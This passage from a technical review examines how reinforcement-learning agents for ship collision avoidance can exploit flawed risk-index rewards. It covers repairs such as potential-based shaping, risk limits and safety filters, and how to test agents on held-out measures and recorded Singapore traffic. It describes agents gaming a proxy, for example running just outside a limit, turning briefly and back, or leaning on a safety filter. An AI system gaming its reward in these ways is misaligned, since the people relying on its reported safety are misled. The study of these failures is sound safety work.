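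Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more precise version of this reply. Small improvements in the proxy also improve the true objective if the proxy covers the features that currently matter most and the agent gives up other features only when it gains something that counts. In the channel example, when the ship is 200 metres from the target ship and 800 from the shoal, another metre from the target ship is worth about twice as much as another metre from the shoal. An index that ignores the shoal therefore works well until the ship nears the middle. After that, the designer has to change the index or stop optimising it.

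This is a good defence of a risk index in a limited role, such as training an agent that starts by steering badly and stays close to ordinary manoeuvres. The defence is weaker if designers train larger networks for longer, or give them more controls, because they don't know when optimising the index will stop helping. The sudden declines that Pan and colleagues found suggest that designers may not be able to predict this point from smaller agents' results. A designer who watched only the index would also miss it in the four-policy example, where the penalty falls from 86 to 58 and then to 48, even though the second improvement makes a collision five times as likely.

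## Changes to the reward and the training

Researchers have tried many ways to repair rewards built on a risk index. Some change the formula, while others keep it and restrict the agent. Few studies of these repairs set out to stop reward hacking. They mostly measure collisions or rule compliance, so the claim that a repair prevents a particular exploit usually rests on reasoning about the formula rather than on an experiment.

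### Repairing the index

In a weighted sum, a good bearing can offset a short distance. Waltz and Okhrin avoid this in their tanker's index by taking the larger of two risk numbers. Taking the larger works only if both numbers measure danger on the same scale. The supply ship's bearing grade is 1 for any ship dead ahead, however far away, so the largest of its grades would stay at 1 even as that ship moved further off. A designer could instead multiply the bearing grade by the distance grade, so that a bad bearing raises the index only slightly at long range.

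The same choice arises with several target ships. *JaxNaviSim* uses the largest clearance penalty among the nearby ships, so three distant ships can't outweigh a close one. But again, a second threat adds no penalty. Combining the scores as if they were independent chances of collision would avoid both problems, though none of the ship rewards described so far does this.

Distance also has to count by itself, because a closest-point formula registers almost nothing for a ship on a parallel course. Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, trained the same model supply ship as Larsen and colleagues with a penalty based on this expression for each sensor ray:

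$$e^{\,\gamma_v \max(0,\,v)\,-\,\gamma_x d}$$

Here *d* is the distance to whatever the ray hits and *v* is the speed at which it approaches. If a neighbouring ship keeps pace on a parallel course, *v* is zero, but the penalty still rises as the gap shrinks. The expression also fixes a flaw in the older reward by Meyer and colleagues, in which the penalty for a fast ship could grow with distance. Speed and distance now have separate terms, so the penalty always falls as distance grows. The reward in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* still has the older form, so it is worth plotting before reuse.

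The new version still has one weakness. Its penalty is a weighted average over all 180 rays, and a small vessel nearby blocks only a few of them.

Sharp limits in a risk index need a gradual slope, like the one inside Yoshioka and Hashimoto's ship domain. For their 340-metre ship, the danger score falls from 0.54 when a target ship is 500 metres to starboard to 0.08 when it is 1,000 metres to starboard, so the agent gains from every extra metre of distance.

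But the reward still has two abrupt steps at the edge of this domain. The penalty includes a fixed 0.5 points whenever the danger is rising, so it jumps as soon as a ship enters. The agent also earns the reward for turning towards the next waypoint only when the total danger is zero. It could therefore still do best by running just outside the edge. This exploit is inferred from the reward's terms, and a slope that continued past the edge would weaken it. However, mild penalties from distant ships would then add up over a long encounter, unless the agent got only the highest score of the episode, as Huck and colleagues' test worker did.

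The published results for these rewards come from the finished formulas, so they can't show how much any one repair contributed.

### Potential-based shaping

A ship can lower its risk score by turning, then turn back before it has gained any real distance. Under an ordinary penalty, it still benefits from the lower score in between. Potential-based shaping cancels that benefit when the score rises again.

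The designer first gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. For a ship, this could be minus the collision risk. Each time the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, the program adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. The example below uses the tanker's scores from the earlier head-on meeting and ignores the discount. The own ship turns 10 degrees, returns to its old course after a minute, and gets clear with a later turn.

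| Moment | Risk | Potential | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 0.50 | −0.50 | |
| Just after the 10-degree turn | 0.33 | −0.33 | +0.17 |
| Back on the old course | 0.53 | −0.53 | −0.20 |
| Clear of the other ship | 0 | 0 | +0.53 |
| Total | | | +0.50 |

The total is the difference between the last potential and the first. A ship that made one early turn and held it would also get 0.50, so the short turn earns nothing extra. With an ordinary penalty equal to the risk at each three-second step, the same minute on the new heading would reduce the total penalty by about 3.4 points.

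With a discount, the intermediate potentials still cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The last term depends only on where the episode began, so it is the same for every policy. If the first term vanishes, shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the best policy therefore stays the same, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the ranking of all the other policies does too. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this form of shaping is essentially the only added reward of its kind that preserves the best policy in every environment.

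That paper also corrects a common misunderstanding by showing that the shaping rewards on individual steps can all be positive, and don't have to be zero or cancel in pairs. With γ at 0.999, a ship that stays at a risk of 0.5 forever gets 0.0005 points at every step. Discounted, these rewards add up to 0.5, exactly what the ship would get by moving to safety at once, so they give it no incentive to remain in danger.

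Shaping of this form removes the incentive to circle. In Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle gained reward for riding towards its goal but lost none for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. The fixed bonuses for turning right in some ship rewards have a similar flaw. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses at every step can favour longer episodes. A single bonus for reaching a milestone avoids repeated rewards, though it can still change which route scores best.

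### When the shaping guarantee fails

The guarantee fails if an episode can end in a state whose potential isn't zero. For an episode of *H* steps, *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the shaped return as the original return plus

$$\gamma^H\,\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The final state *s*H depends on what the agent did, so the agent can now gain by choosing which state it is in when time runs out. The tanker's episodes last up to 1,500 steps with a discount factor of 0.999, so about 22 percent of the final potential would remain in the return, compared with almost nothing at a factor of 0.99.

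The usual fix is to set the potential of every final state to zero, as *JaxNaviSim* does for its goal term. If the potential is minus the risk, a ship that collides moves from a potential of nearly −1 to 0, so it receives a bonus of about 1 point at the moment of impact. The bonus only returns what the ship lost as the risk rose, and the real collision penalty still applies. Removing the bonus because it looks wrong would break the guarantee.

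Zero final potentials also make shaping less helpful. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task that gives a reward only at the goal. With zero final potentials, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, however close the agent came. The researchers therefore kept non-zero final potentials in their method.

The idea extends to potentials that change over time, but a method for converting any advice into a potential turned out to alter the best policy, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). Behboudian and co-workers instead proposed fading out the extra reward by the end of training.

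For ships, the main limitation is the guarantee itself, because shaping can't make the best policy any safer than it is under the original reward. If that reward penalises only collisions, the agent still has no reason to leave a wider margin. An ordinary risk penalty speeds up learning and also gives the agent a reason to keep its distance, but converting the penalty to a potential keeps only the faster learning. None of the ship rewards described so far uses a collision risk index as a potential, so nobody has measured the effect on ships.

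### Risk as a limit

In a weighted reward, enough progress can always pay for more risk. A constrained problem keeps the two apart. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, give the standard form:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le C$$

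The reward *r* covers the voyage, *c* measures risk and *C* is the limit on risk. The usual method subtracts λ*c* from the reward and adjusts λ during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is below the limit. The designer chooses a tolerable amount of risk and no longer has to guess how many metres of progress a given risk is worth.

Setting a limit on a flawed risk index does not correct the flaws in the index. In the earlier four-policy example, a limit that allowed the early turn would also allow the close pass, which was far more dangerous but had a lower total penalty.

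Even with a better index, an agent can exploit a limit that applies to an average. With the corrected penalties from that example, suppose the limit is 120, which is the total for waiting, and the late turn saves the most time. The agent can then make the late turn on 6.25 percent of voyages and the early turn on the rest, for an average of exactly 120. Its chance of collision is 0.34 percent, almost six times that of waiting, which also meets the limit. Like Basak and Shapiro's investor, it takes the permitted risk where it would give up the most by staying safe. This exploit is derived from the example. A designer could weaken it by limiting each voyage separately, or by making the penalty rise steeply with the severity of the worst moment.

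Hu and colleagues limit a predicted risk:

$$f = \beta\,\hat c + (1-\beta)\,\hat\sigma$$

where *ĉ* is the predicted cost and *σ̂* is the uncertainty of the prediction. Including uncertainty discourages the agent from seeking situations that its model doesn't understand. But this is again a weighted sum. With β at one half, a confident prediction of a cost of 0.6 counts the same as a cost of 0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.4.

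Hu and colleagues report that their system had fewer collisions and violations than other learning methods and human drivers. Besides the limit, the system has a learned model of the surrounding vehicles and an adjustable safety margin, so comparing it with other systems can't isolate the effect of the limit. They note that constrained methods often fail to reach zero violations. As violations become rare, the agent has fewer examples to learn from, the same problem that led designers to use dense penalties.

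### Filters that overrule the agent

A safety filter checks each action just before the ship carries it out. Vaaler and colleagues tested a predictive version. The agent proposes a thrust and a turning force, and the filter looks for the sequence of controls that starts as close as possible to that proposal and stays safe for the next 25 seconds:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{49}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{agent}}\|_W^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad d_i \ge d_{\text{safe}}, \quad i = 0,\dots,50$$

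The *u*'s are the controls at half-second intervals, and *d*i is the predicted distance to each hazard. The sequence must also end in a state from which a simple controller could keep the ship safe indefinitely. The weights *W* make a change in thrust count 100 times as much as a comparable change in turning force, so the filter usually steers instead of braking.

The system uses the same kind of collision risk index as Larsen and colleagues' reward, but only in its perception, where a network trained to estimate the index helps the agent interpret its sensor readings. The reward uses the distance expression given above, and the filter uses plain distance, so an agent that found a way to lower the index would gain nothing from the filter.

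In tests of 100 episodes each, the agent trained without a filter avoided collisions in 98 percent of episodes with fixed obstacles, 96 percent when moving ships were added, and 95 percent when currents and other disturbances were added too. The agent with the filter had no collisions in any of the three tests. The difference of 11 collisions against none in 300 episodes is too large to attribute to chance. Early in training, the agent without the filter crashed in about 40 percent of episodes with fixed obstacles, while the agent with the filter never did.

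The comparison somewhat favours the filter, which received the position, shape and velocity of every target ship, while the agent without the filter had only distance sensors. When Vaaler and colleagues limited the filter to those sensors, it no longer prevented every collision with moving ships in training.

The filter also did well among recorded ships in the Trondheim Fjord. On the crossing, the collision rate fell from 17 percent to zero. Over all three parts of the fjord, the filtered agent collided 3 times in 300 episodes. In one case, a target ship that would have crossed safely ahead turned towards the agent, leaving it no room to escape. The filter assumes that other ships hold their course, as the closest-point formulas do.

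On one voyage, the filtered ship got stuck beside another vessel and travelled parallel to it until it was several hundred metres off its own path. This is the nearest observed case to the parallel-course exploit. Vaaler and colleagues think the ship had tried to pass ahead and failed, so the case is better evidence of a filter preventing a manoeuvre than of an agent exploiting a risk index.

A filter that makes the smallest possible change also acts as late as possible. Vaaler and colleagues' ship got very close to obstacles before the filter began to correct it. This prevents contact, but it is the opposite of the early and substantial action in Rule 16. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* describes a filter that first adds a starboard turn to the agent's action, and increases the turn as the signal for a rule-governed encounter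 gets stronger. It then picks the nearest action that meets its safety conditions. In dense encounters the filter may relax those conditions for a penalty, so protection is weakest where several ships leave little room.

### Learning to lean on the filter

An agent that never experiences a collision may not learn to avoid one. Vaaler and colleagues tested this by training agents with the filter on and then switching it off in 100 episodes with fixed obstacles. They varied the penalty for closeness and the penalty for each correction by the filter.

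| Penalties during training | Episodes without a collision, filter off |
|---|---|
| Closeness and corrections | 99% |
| Closeness only | 99% |
| Corrections only | 94% |
| Neither | 23% |

The agent trained with neither penalty came to depend on the filter. Either penalty alone prevented most of this dependence, and adding the correction penalty to the closeness penalty made no measurable difference. The filter therefore doesn't replace a good dense reward. A penalty for corrections also has to be large enough to discourage the agent from relying on them. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance*, a collision subtracts 50 points but an emergency manoeuvre subtracts only half a point, so an agent could score higher by leaving a difficult turn to the emergency controller if that saved more than half a point elsewhere. This exploit is inferred from the size of the penalties.

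Designers can also add a filter after training. *JaxNaviSim* tests one on ships in the anchorages off Singapore, steered by a network trained to imitate recorded ships. The filter predicts where nearby vessels will go and replaces a dangerous plan with a slower, turned or more direct one. Collisions fell from 20–45 percent of episodes to 1–3 percent, depending on the anchorage, while the share of ships that reached their goal either rose or hardly changed.

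In the most crowded anchorage, the typical closest distance between hulls rose from 8.5 to 31.6 metres, but it was 76 metres for the recorded ships. The filter also removed a smaller share of collisions with moving ships (76 percent in one anchorage) than with anchored ones (98 percent). With random position errors of 10 metres or more at each step, it no longer reduced collisions.

### Training on counterexamples

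An agent can do well in ordinary traffic because such traffic seldom tests it. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, a program repeatedly searches for situations where the agent breaks the rules, and the agent then trains on them. The program needs an exact definition of a violation, so the researchers wrote the give-way rules in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about what must happen and when.

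Once an encounter has lasted 60 seconds, the own ship must alter course by at least 20 degrees within the next 75 seconds and must be off the collision course at some moment within the next 150 seconds. This closes the exploit in which a 2-degree turn moves a target ship across the bow and improves the score. The program also calculates a robustness value, which shows roughly how many seconds the ship is from breaking the rule, or how far past the limit it already is.

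An agent could get a good compliance rate by never meeting another ship, since a rule of this kind is satisfied if there is no encounter. The researchers therefore score the encounter and the response separately. The search first moves the target ship until there is an encounter, then looks for the weakest response. The target ship must also obey the rules, which ensures that the agent is at fault. In each round, the program searches for 16 new situations, with up to 320 trials for each, and adds them to a pool of 1,024 that the agent trains on.

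The researchers compared three search methods with ordinary training on random encounters, using ten training runs of 20 million steps for each. The next table gives averages, with the range across the three search methods.

| Test | Measure | Ordinary training | Training on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random encounters | Followed the rules when they applied | 78% | 89–90% |
| | Rules applied | 21% | 33–38% |
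| | Followed the rules or had no encounter | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| | Reached the goal | 75% | 44–47% |
| Counterexamples | Followed the rules when they applied | 36% | 72–73% |

The result on random encounters is more convincing, because the ordinary agent had trained on exactly that kind of traffic and the researchers had tuned the training for it. The counterexamples come from the other agents' training pools, which gives those agents an advantage.

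The new agents clearly respond better when a rule applies, but they also get into more encounters, so the share of all random voyages with a violation fell only from 4.3 percent to about 3.5 percent. The agents reach their goals much less often, too. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between obeying the rules and arriving. The time limit probably makes it worse, because a typical voyage is about 10 kilometres and has to finish within 20 minutes. At 10 metres per second, the fastest speed without a penalty, the straight route takes about 16 minutes, which leaves little time for a wide detour.

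The agent can still exploit gaps in the written rule. The formula only requires the ship to be 20 degrees off its old course at one moment, and off the collision course at one moment. The ship could turn, satisfy both conditions and turn back, and it wouldn't have to act again until a new encounter had lasted a minute. The heading penalty stops during an encounter and resumes afterwards, which gives the agent a reason to turn back early. Nobody reports an agent that did this, but the search program couldn't find such behaviour because it looks for violations of the same formula.

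The method also covers only two ships. With three or more, the rules can conflict. For example, a ship may have to hold its course for one vessel and give way to another. A search would then find violations that no agent could avoid.

### Random thresholds and unfamiliar traffic

If an agent learns to stay close to a fixed limit, the designer could keep changing the limit. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained simulated cars this way, though to create varied traffic rather than to prevent reward hacking. At the start of each episode, every car draws ten settings at random. They include a time-to-collision threshold between 0 and 10 seconds, below which the car loses 0.1 points per step, and a collision penalty weight between 0 and 3.

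The cars can see their settings, so a car with a 3-second threshold can still learn to stay just above 3 seconds. Hiding the settings would change this. The car would then have to act on the average penalty over all possible thresholds:

$$0.1\left(1-\frac{\text{TTC}}{10}\right)\quad\text{for a TTC below 10 seconds}$$

Randomising a hidden threshold turns the step in the penalty into a slope on average, so a designer could use a smooth penalty directly. Distelzweig and colleagues didn't test hidden settings.

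Random thresholds also can't add information that an index doesn't measure, so time-to-collision still misses tailgating at equal speeds. In the published examples, cars with an aggressive profile (a 1-second threshold and low penalties) follow each other very closely, while cars with a cautious profile (an 8-second threshold) leave larger gaps. The profiles differ in several settings, so the examples don't show that the threshold alone caused the tailgating.

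Distelzweig and colleagues changed one setting at a time and measured the collision rate over 1,000 scenarios. Removing a 3-second threshold raised the rate from 3.7 to 4.8 percent, and cutting the collision penalty to a tenth of its value raised it from 3.7 to 4.9 percent. Both increases are in the expected direction, but each amounts to about a dozen collisions and could be partly due to chance.

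Varying the traffic in training may matter more than varying the reward. Distelzweig and colleagues also trained cars with a fixed reward among copies of themselves. In the more difficult scenarios, these cars caused a collision in 0.5 percent of drives among their own copies, 4 percent among cars that followed a standard set of driving rules, and 21 percent among cars that repeated recorded human drives. The recorded cars never react, which makes that test harder. But the gap didn't close with more training, and a more detailed reward made it wider. A ship agent trained only with target ships on straight courses may have a similar weakness.

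### Staying close to recorded traffic

A risk index is most reliable for manoeuvres like those of the ships it was designed for. A designer can therefore penalise the agent for departing from a reference policy, usually a network that imitates human crews:

$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \beta\, D(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

*D* measures how much the agent's choice of actions differs from the reference's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages strange manoeuvres, including exploits that the designer hasn't thought of.

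*JaxNaviSim* tests one learning method with and without such a penalty, in busy water off Singapore. Its reward includes progress, clearance and collisions. Each entry gives the share of voyages that reached the goal, then the share with a collision, averaged over three training runs. In the anchorage, one trained ship moves among recorded traffic, while in the other four areas copies of the same policy steer all the ships.

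| Area | Reward alone | Reward with reference penalty | Imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchorage | 34%, 43% | 88%, 22% | 89%, 20% |
| Intersection 1 | 93%, 65% | 99.6%, 10% | 95%, 13% |
| Intersection 2 | 68%, 57% | 99.6%, 9% | 97%, 10% |
| Eastern traffic lanes | 93%, 68% | 94%, 14% | 91%, 14% |
| Western traffic lanes | 99%, 56% | 43%, 7% | 94%, 11% |

Penalizing departures from recorded traffic made the trained ships much safer in every area. Without the penalty, most ships in three areas reached their goals, but more than half of the voyages there included a collision. It looks as if the agent accepted collisions in order to make progress, particularly since a collision doesn't end an episode in this simulator. The collisions could also reflect a training failure, because results in the anchorage varied enormously from run to run. Comparing the rewards of voyages with and without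 collisions would help distinguish the two explanations.

The reference penalty also has drawbacks. In the western lanes, fewer than half of the ships reached their goal. In the anchorage, reinforcement learning with the penalty did no better than imitation alone, and both had a collision in at least a fifth of episodes. An agent kept close to a flawed reference copies its flaws, and recorded traffic contains few emergencies that could teach it how to escape one.

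The penalty also compares actions one step at a time, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee depends on how often the agent reaches each situation. Many small differences in steering can still take a ship somewhere the recorded crews never went.

### Remedies and exploits

In the table, "derived" means that the benefit follows from the formula and no experiment has isolated it.

| Remedy | Exploit it addresses | Evidence | What stays open |
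|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of two risk estimates | a good value on one part pays for a bad value on another | derived | the smaller estimate gives no guidance |
| Plain distance in the index | travelling beside another ship | derived | small vessels can count for little in an average |
| Slope instead of a step | passing just outside a limit | derived | mild penalties add up over time |
| Potential-based shaping | brief turns, circling for bonuses | proved, but untested with a ship risk index | no extra safety margin; final potentials must be zero |
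| Limit on risk | buying progress with risk | good results in driving, but not for the limit alone | the agent can save its allowance for a few dangerous voyages |
| Safety filter | collisions, whatever the reward encourages | 11 collisions without it and none with it, in 300 episodes each | late action, ships that turn, position errors |
| Written rules and counterexamples | turns too small to count; failures that are rare in training | compliance in random encounters up from 78% to about 90% | temporary turns; fewer arrivals |
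| Random thresholds | running along a known limit | derived, and only if the agent can't see the threshold | anything the score doesn't measure, such as tailgating |
| Penalty for leaving a reference policy | unusual manoeuvres of any kind | collisions down from 56–68% to 7–14% in four traffic areas | flaws in the reference; fewer arrivals in one area |

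## Testing with measures the agent was not trained on

A ship's training penalty may fall because the ship has become safer, or only because it has learned to lower the penalty without becoming safer. To tell which, a tester needs held-out measures, which are measures of safety that were not used in training. Checks on a reward before training can catch some faults, as they did with driving rewards, but only tests of the trained ship can reveal an exploit that nobody thought to look for.

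### Scoring the same voyages several ways

The tester trains an agent on one index, then runs it without further training through encounters it hasn't met before. The simulator saves the position, heading and speed of every ship. The tester scores these tracks using the training index, several other indices, and plain outcomes such as collisions, passing distances and arrivals. An earlier version of the agent sails the same encounters for comparison. If the later version does better on the training index but not on the other measures, the tester replays the voyages where the scores disagree most.

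The indices used for testing should have different gaps from the training index. Kearon's sum would be a poor check on an index made from DCPA and TCPA, because it uses the same two numbers. Huang and van Gelder's share of blocked manoeuvres would be better, because it also accounts for third ships and the own ship's ability to turn. Some exploits need a more specific check.

| Suspected exploit | What to measure on the saved tracks |
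|---|---|
| Turning briefly, then turning back | closest distance the ships actually reached |
| Travelling beside another ship | minutes spent within a mile of it |
| Running just outside a limit | whether passing distances bunch just beyond the limit |
| Turning only enough to improve the bearing | size of the largest course change, and when it began |
| Quitting or waiting | arrival rate, and the reason each episode ended |

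The numbers in the next table are invented. Three successive versions of one agent trained on a closest-point index each sail the same 1,000 encounters.

| Measure | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training penalty | 40 | 30 | 22 |
| Manoeuvres blocked at the worst moment | 45% | 35% | 47% |
| Median closest distance between hulls (metres) | 620 | 810 | 560 |
| Voyages with a pass closer than 200 metres | 60 | 20 | 70 |
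| Collisions | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Arrivals | 970 | 972 | 975 |

Every measure improves from A to B, so B is probably safer. From B to C the training penalty falls by another quarter, but the ship passes closer to others and has fewer ways out. A designer who saw only the first row would choose C. There are too few collisions to show that C is worse, since a change from 1 to 3 could easily be chance. The rise in close passes from 20 to 70 is much stronger evidence, so passing distances are worth recording even when collisions are the real concern.

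The disagreement doesn't show which measure is at fault, so the tester has to look at the tracks. A median of 560 metres may be safe, and C may waste less time on detours. But if C often turns away and then back again, it has probably learned to exploit the index.

If a designer compares many versions and keeps the one with the best held-out scores, those scores become a target too. It therefore makes sense to save one measure and one set of encounters for a single final test.

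Zhao and colleagues compared six reward designs on the same outcomes, partly because the field had no agreed way of testing. One design rewarded ships for staying near the route and penalized collision risk, but had no term for heading. Ships with this reward finished at a larger angle to the route than ships rewarded only for safe arrival. The average angle was 19 degrees instead of 15 in crossings, 24 instead of 18 in head-on meetings, and 18 instead of 13 in overtakings. A steep return brings a ship back to its route sooner, which may explain the difference. When they added a term for heading, the angle fell to between 5 and 7 degrees.

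### Choosing the encounters

Everyone uses the same starting positions in the Imazu problems, so designers can compare a new ship with published ones, but they can also keep adjusting a reward until the ship passes every problem. Waltz and Okhrin assume a sea without wind, waves or currents.

A scenario sweep varies the starting conditions systematically. Ten values each for a target ship's bearing, distance, course and speed make 10,000 encounters with one target ship and a trillion with three, so testers have to sample. Sitorus and colleagues mention Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a limited number of tests over the full range of every variable. A sweep should also vary the controller's own settings. In simulations by the Swedish maritime centre Lighthouse (2023), changing a few parameters of a collision avoidance algorithm led to different manoeuvres, and Lighthouse warns that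 autonomous ships may be hard for others to predict.

Replayed traffic contains combinations of ships that a designer might not think of. But the recorded ships follow their old tracks whatever the tested ship does, so they may run into a ship that any real crew would have avoided. Replay also can't show how two controllers respond to each other.

A compliance score for the COLREGs should be reported with the number of encounters in which a rule applied, since a ship that meets no other vessels breaks no rules. The score should also use a different formula from any used to express the rules in training. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, a temporary turn could satisfy the written rules, and it would also get full marks in a test that used the same formula. A held-out formula could require the ship to keep clear until the other vessel is well past.

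Target ships that turn are the hardest to choose well. Some should give way late, some turn the wrong way, and some respond sensibly to the tested ship. An adversary can search for the most dangerous turns, but the share of its attempts that end in a collision doesn't measure how often the tested ship would fail in ordinary traffic.

### JaxNaviSim's learned ships

*JaxNaviSim*, from November 2026, combines several of these tests. It uses about 141 million position reports from 2024, covering more than 30,000 vessels in eight busy areas of the Singapore Strait. Each recorded passage becomes a task in which the agent must steer that ship from where it entered the area to where it anchored or left. Agents train on data from January to September and are tested on 21,341 voyages from October to December, in four groups of anchorages.

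The benchmark counts a ship as having arrived if it comes within 100 metres of its goal, or 200 metres in the traffic lanes, at roughly the recorded time. It counts a collision when the outlines of two hulls overlap. It also measures the closest distance between hulls along the track the ship actually sailed, so the result doesn't depend on a forecast.

The next table gives simple averages over the four anchorage groups. The first policy only imitates recorded ships. The next four start from that policy and use the benchmark's reward to improve it, and the last adds the safety filter described earlier.

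| Policy | Arrived on time | Collided | Median closest distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 87.5% | 29.7% | 58 |
| Further training in the simulator (ReinFlow) | 90.5% | 30.4% | 57 |
| Further training, with a penalty for leaving recorded behaviour (HR-PPO) | 89.2% | 31.3% | 52 |
| Further training on recorded voyages (QC-FQL) | 92.1% | 29.1% | 60 |
| Best of 16 proposals by estimated reward (DEAS-BoN) | 93.3% | 29.6% | 58 |
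| Imitation with the safety filter | 88.6% | 2.2% | 68 |

All four methods that used the reward brought more ships to their goals, but none made them much safer. The recorded ships kept a median distance of about 105 metres. The filter's low collision rate shows that safer actions were available.

The reward gives 200 points for arriving, −20 for a collision and −50 for leaving the area. (The program multiplies everything by 0.05, which doesn't change how the policies rank.) In the printed formula, the collision penalty applies at every ten-second step in which the hulls overlap. If each collision lasts one step, and we ignore discounting and the other terms, the best-of-16 policy earns about 181 points per voyage and the filtered policy about 177, even though the best-of-16 policy has 13 times as many collisions. If each collision lasts two steps, the filtered policy scores slightly higher.

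This gap is calculated from the formula and the published rates, because the results tables don't give the agents' returns. Collisions and clearance are also part of the reward, so they are weaker tests than a measure the reward leaves out entirely.

Results from one agent show why a tester should look beyond the collision rate. In the western anchorages, reinforcement learning without imitation brought 98 percent of ships to their goals, compared with 78 percent for imitation alone. The collision rates were similar, at 27 and 25 percent. But with reinforcement learning, the median closest distance was 45 metres, compared with 80 for imitation, and the ships strayed about ten times as far from the recorded tracks by the benchmark's measure.

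Across the anchorages, this was also the only one of the methods that kept updating their decisions to turn ships more sharply than recorded ships turned. The standard simulator lets a ship change heading by up to 45 degrees in ten seconds and doesn't model its inertia. An agent can therefore learn manoeuvres that no cargo ship could make. Testing against a turning limit not used in training would expose them.

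Not every held-out measure is useful. One forecasting model stayed closest to the recorded tracks in all four anchorage groups, but in the largest group it reached the goal in only 53 percent of voyages. The model planned the whole track at the start and never corrected it.

The benchmark has weaknesses of its own. The position reports are about three minutes apart, and the simulator fills the gaps with straight lines, so a passing distance of a few tens of metres is only approximate. The simulator checks for contact every ten seconds and can miss a brief collision, because two ships with a relative speed of 14.8 metres per second cover 148 metres between checks. Small craft that don't broadcast their positions are absent. The researchers also chose each agent's final version by its test results. This made little difference, since arrivals fell by only 0.19 percentage points on average when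 they chose by October's results instead and tested on November and December.

In the traffic lanes, collision rates were generally higher when copies of a policy steered all the ships than when the policy steered one ship among recorded traffic. A good result in recorded traffic may therefore not carry over to traffic that responds to the ship.

### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of encounters, its chance of getting through *n* independent encounters without a failure is

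$$(1-p)^n$$

The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Encounters without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An agent with a true failure rate above 3 percent would complete 100 encounters without a failure less than one time in twenty. One failure would raise the bound from 3 percent to about 4.7 percent.

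The bound holds only for encounters drawn at random from the same source as the test encounters. Testing a hundred head-on meetings at slightly different angles doesn't show how the agent handles overtaking or a target ship that turns. The 24 Around the Clock tests aren't a random sample, so even the 12 percent bound doesn't strictly apply to them. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic, repeating one of those tests a hundred times gives the same result each time.

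The designer also has to settle on one agent before the test. Suppose the designer tries 20 agents that each fail in 3 percent of encounters. Each has about a 4.8 percent chance of getting through 100 encounters without a failure, so on average about one of the 20 will have a perfect record by luck. If the designer publishes only that agent, the 3 percent bound is misleading.

Real collisions are far rarer than these tests can detect. In the American figures given earlier, they involved fewer than two ships per 10,000 voyages. A tester would need about 30,000 voyages without a collision to show, at this level of confidence, that an agent's rate is below 1 in 10,000. *JaxNaviSim* runs a learned policy at about 22,000 steps per second on a consumer graphics card, so simulating 30,000 anchorage voyages of about 90 steps would take roughly two minutes. Making the simulated traffic resemble the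 traffic that the ship will meet is much harder.

Sitorus and colleagues distinguish testing, which checks a selection of conditions, from verification, which proves that a system meets its requirement in every condition. By this definition, even 30,000 voyages without a failure would not verify a system.

### When the measures share an assumption

The held-out indices may have the same blind spot as the training index, because most of them forecast from the ships' present courses and speeds. In the earlier head-on meeting, the 10-degree turn that lowers the tanker's collision risk also lowers the degree of domain violation, from 1 to 0.25 with Goodwin's distances. This agreement looks like confirmation, but both indices are wrong if the own ship soon turns back.

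Passing distances along the sailed track avoid this problem because they record what happened, but they still depend on the simulator. If every target ship holds its course in both training and testing, an agent that relies on this will pass the test. The same is true if the agent relies on perfect position reports or on a simulated hull that responds too quickly.

An independent check would therefore change the simulation as well as the score. Another team could supply the ship model and the target ships, including some steered by people, and add wind, currents and late or inaccurate position reports. Officers who had no part in designing the index could judge the tracks without seeing its scores. None of the ship studies described so far did all of this. Sea trials would avoid the simulator's assumptions, but they are too slow and costly to measure rare failures, and nobody would deliberately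 stage the most dangerous encounters.

### What regulators ask for in 2026

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency for shipping. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect on 1 July 2026 for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. It is voluntary for now, though IMarEST's *MASS Code*, an article from a marine engineering institute, reports that it should become mandatory by January 2032. Its main provisions on testing are these:

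- The developer writes a test plan that takes account of the highest-risk functions, and the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) approves it.
- Testing includes detailed simulation, then tests of components, of components working together, and of the whole system.
- Validation covers normal, abnormal and adverse conditions.
- A ship may begin sea trials under a provisional certificate, which limits them to a stated area and period.
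- Major changes to the autonomous systems, including some software updates, lead to a new survey.

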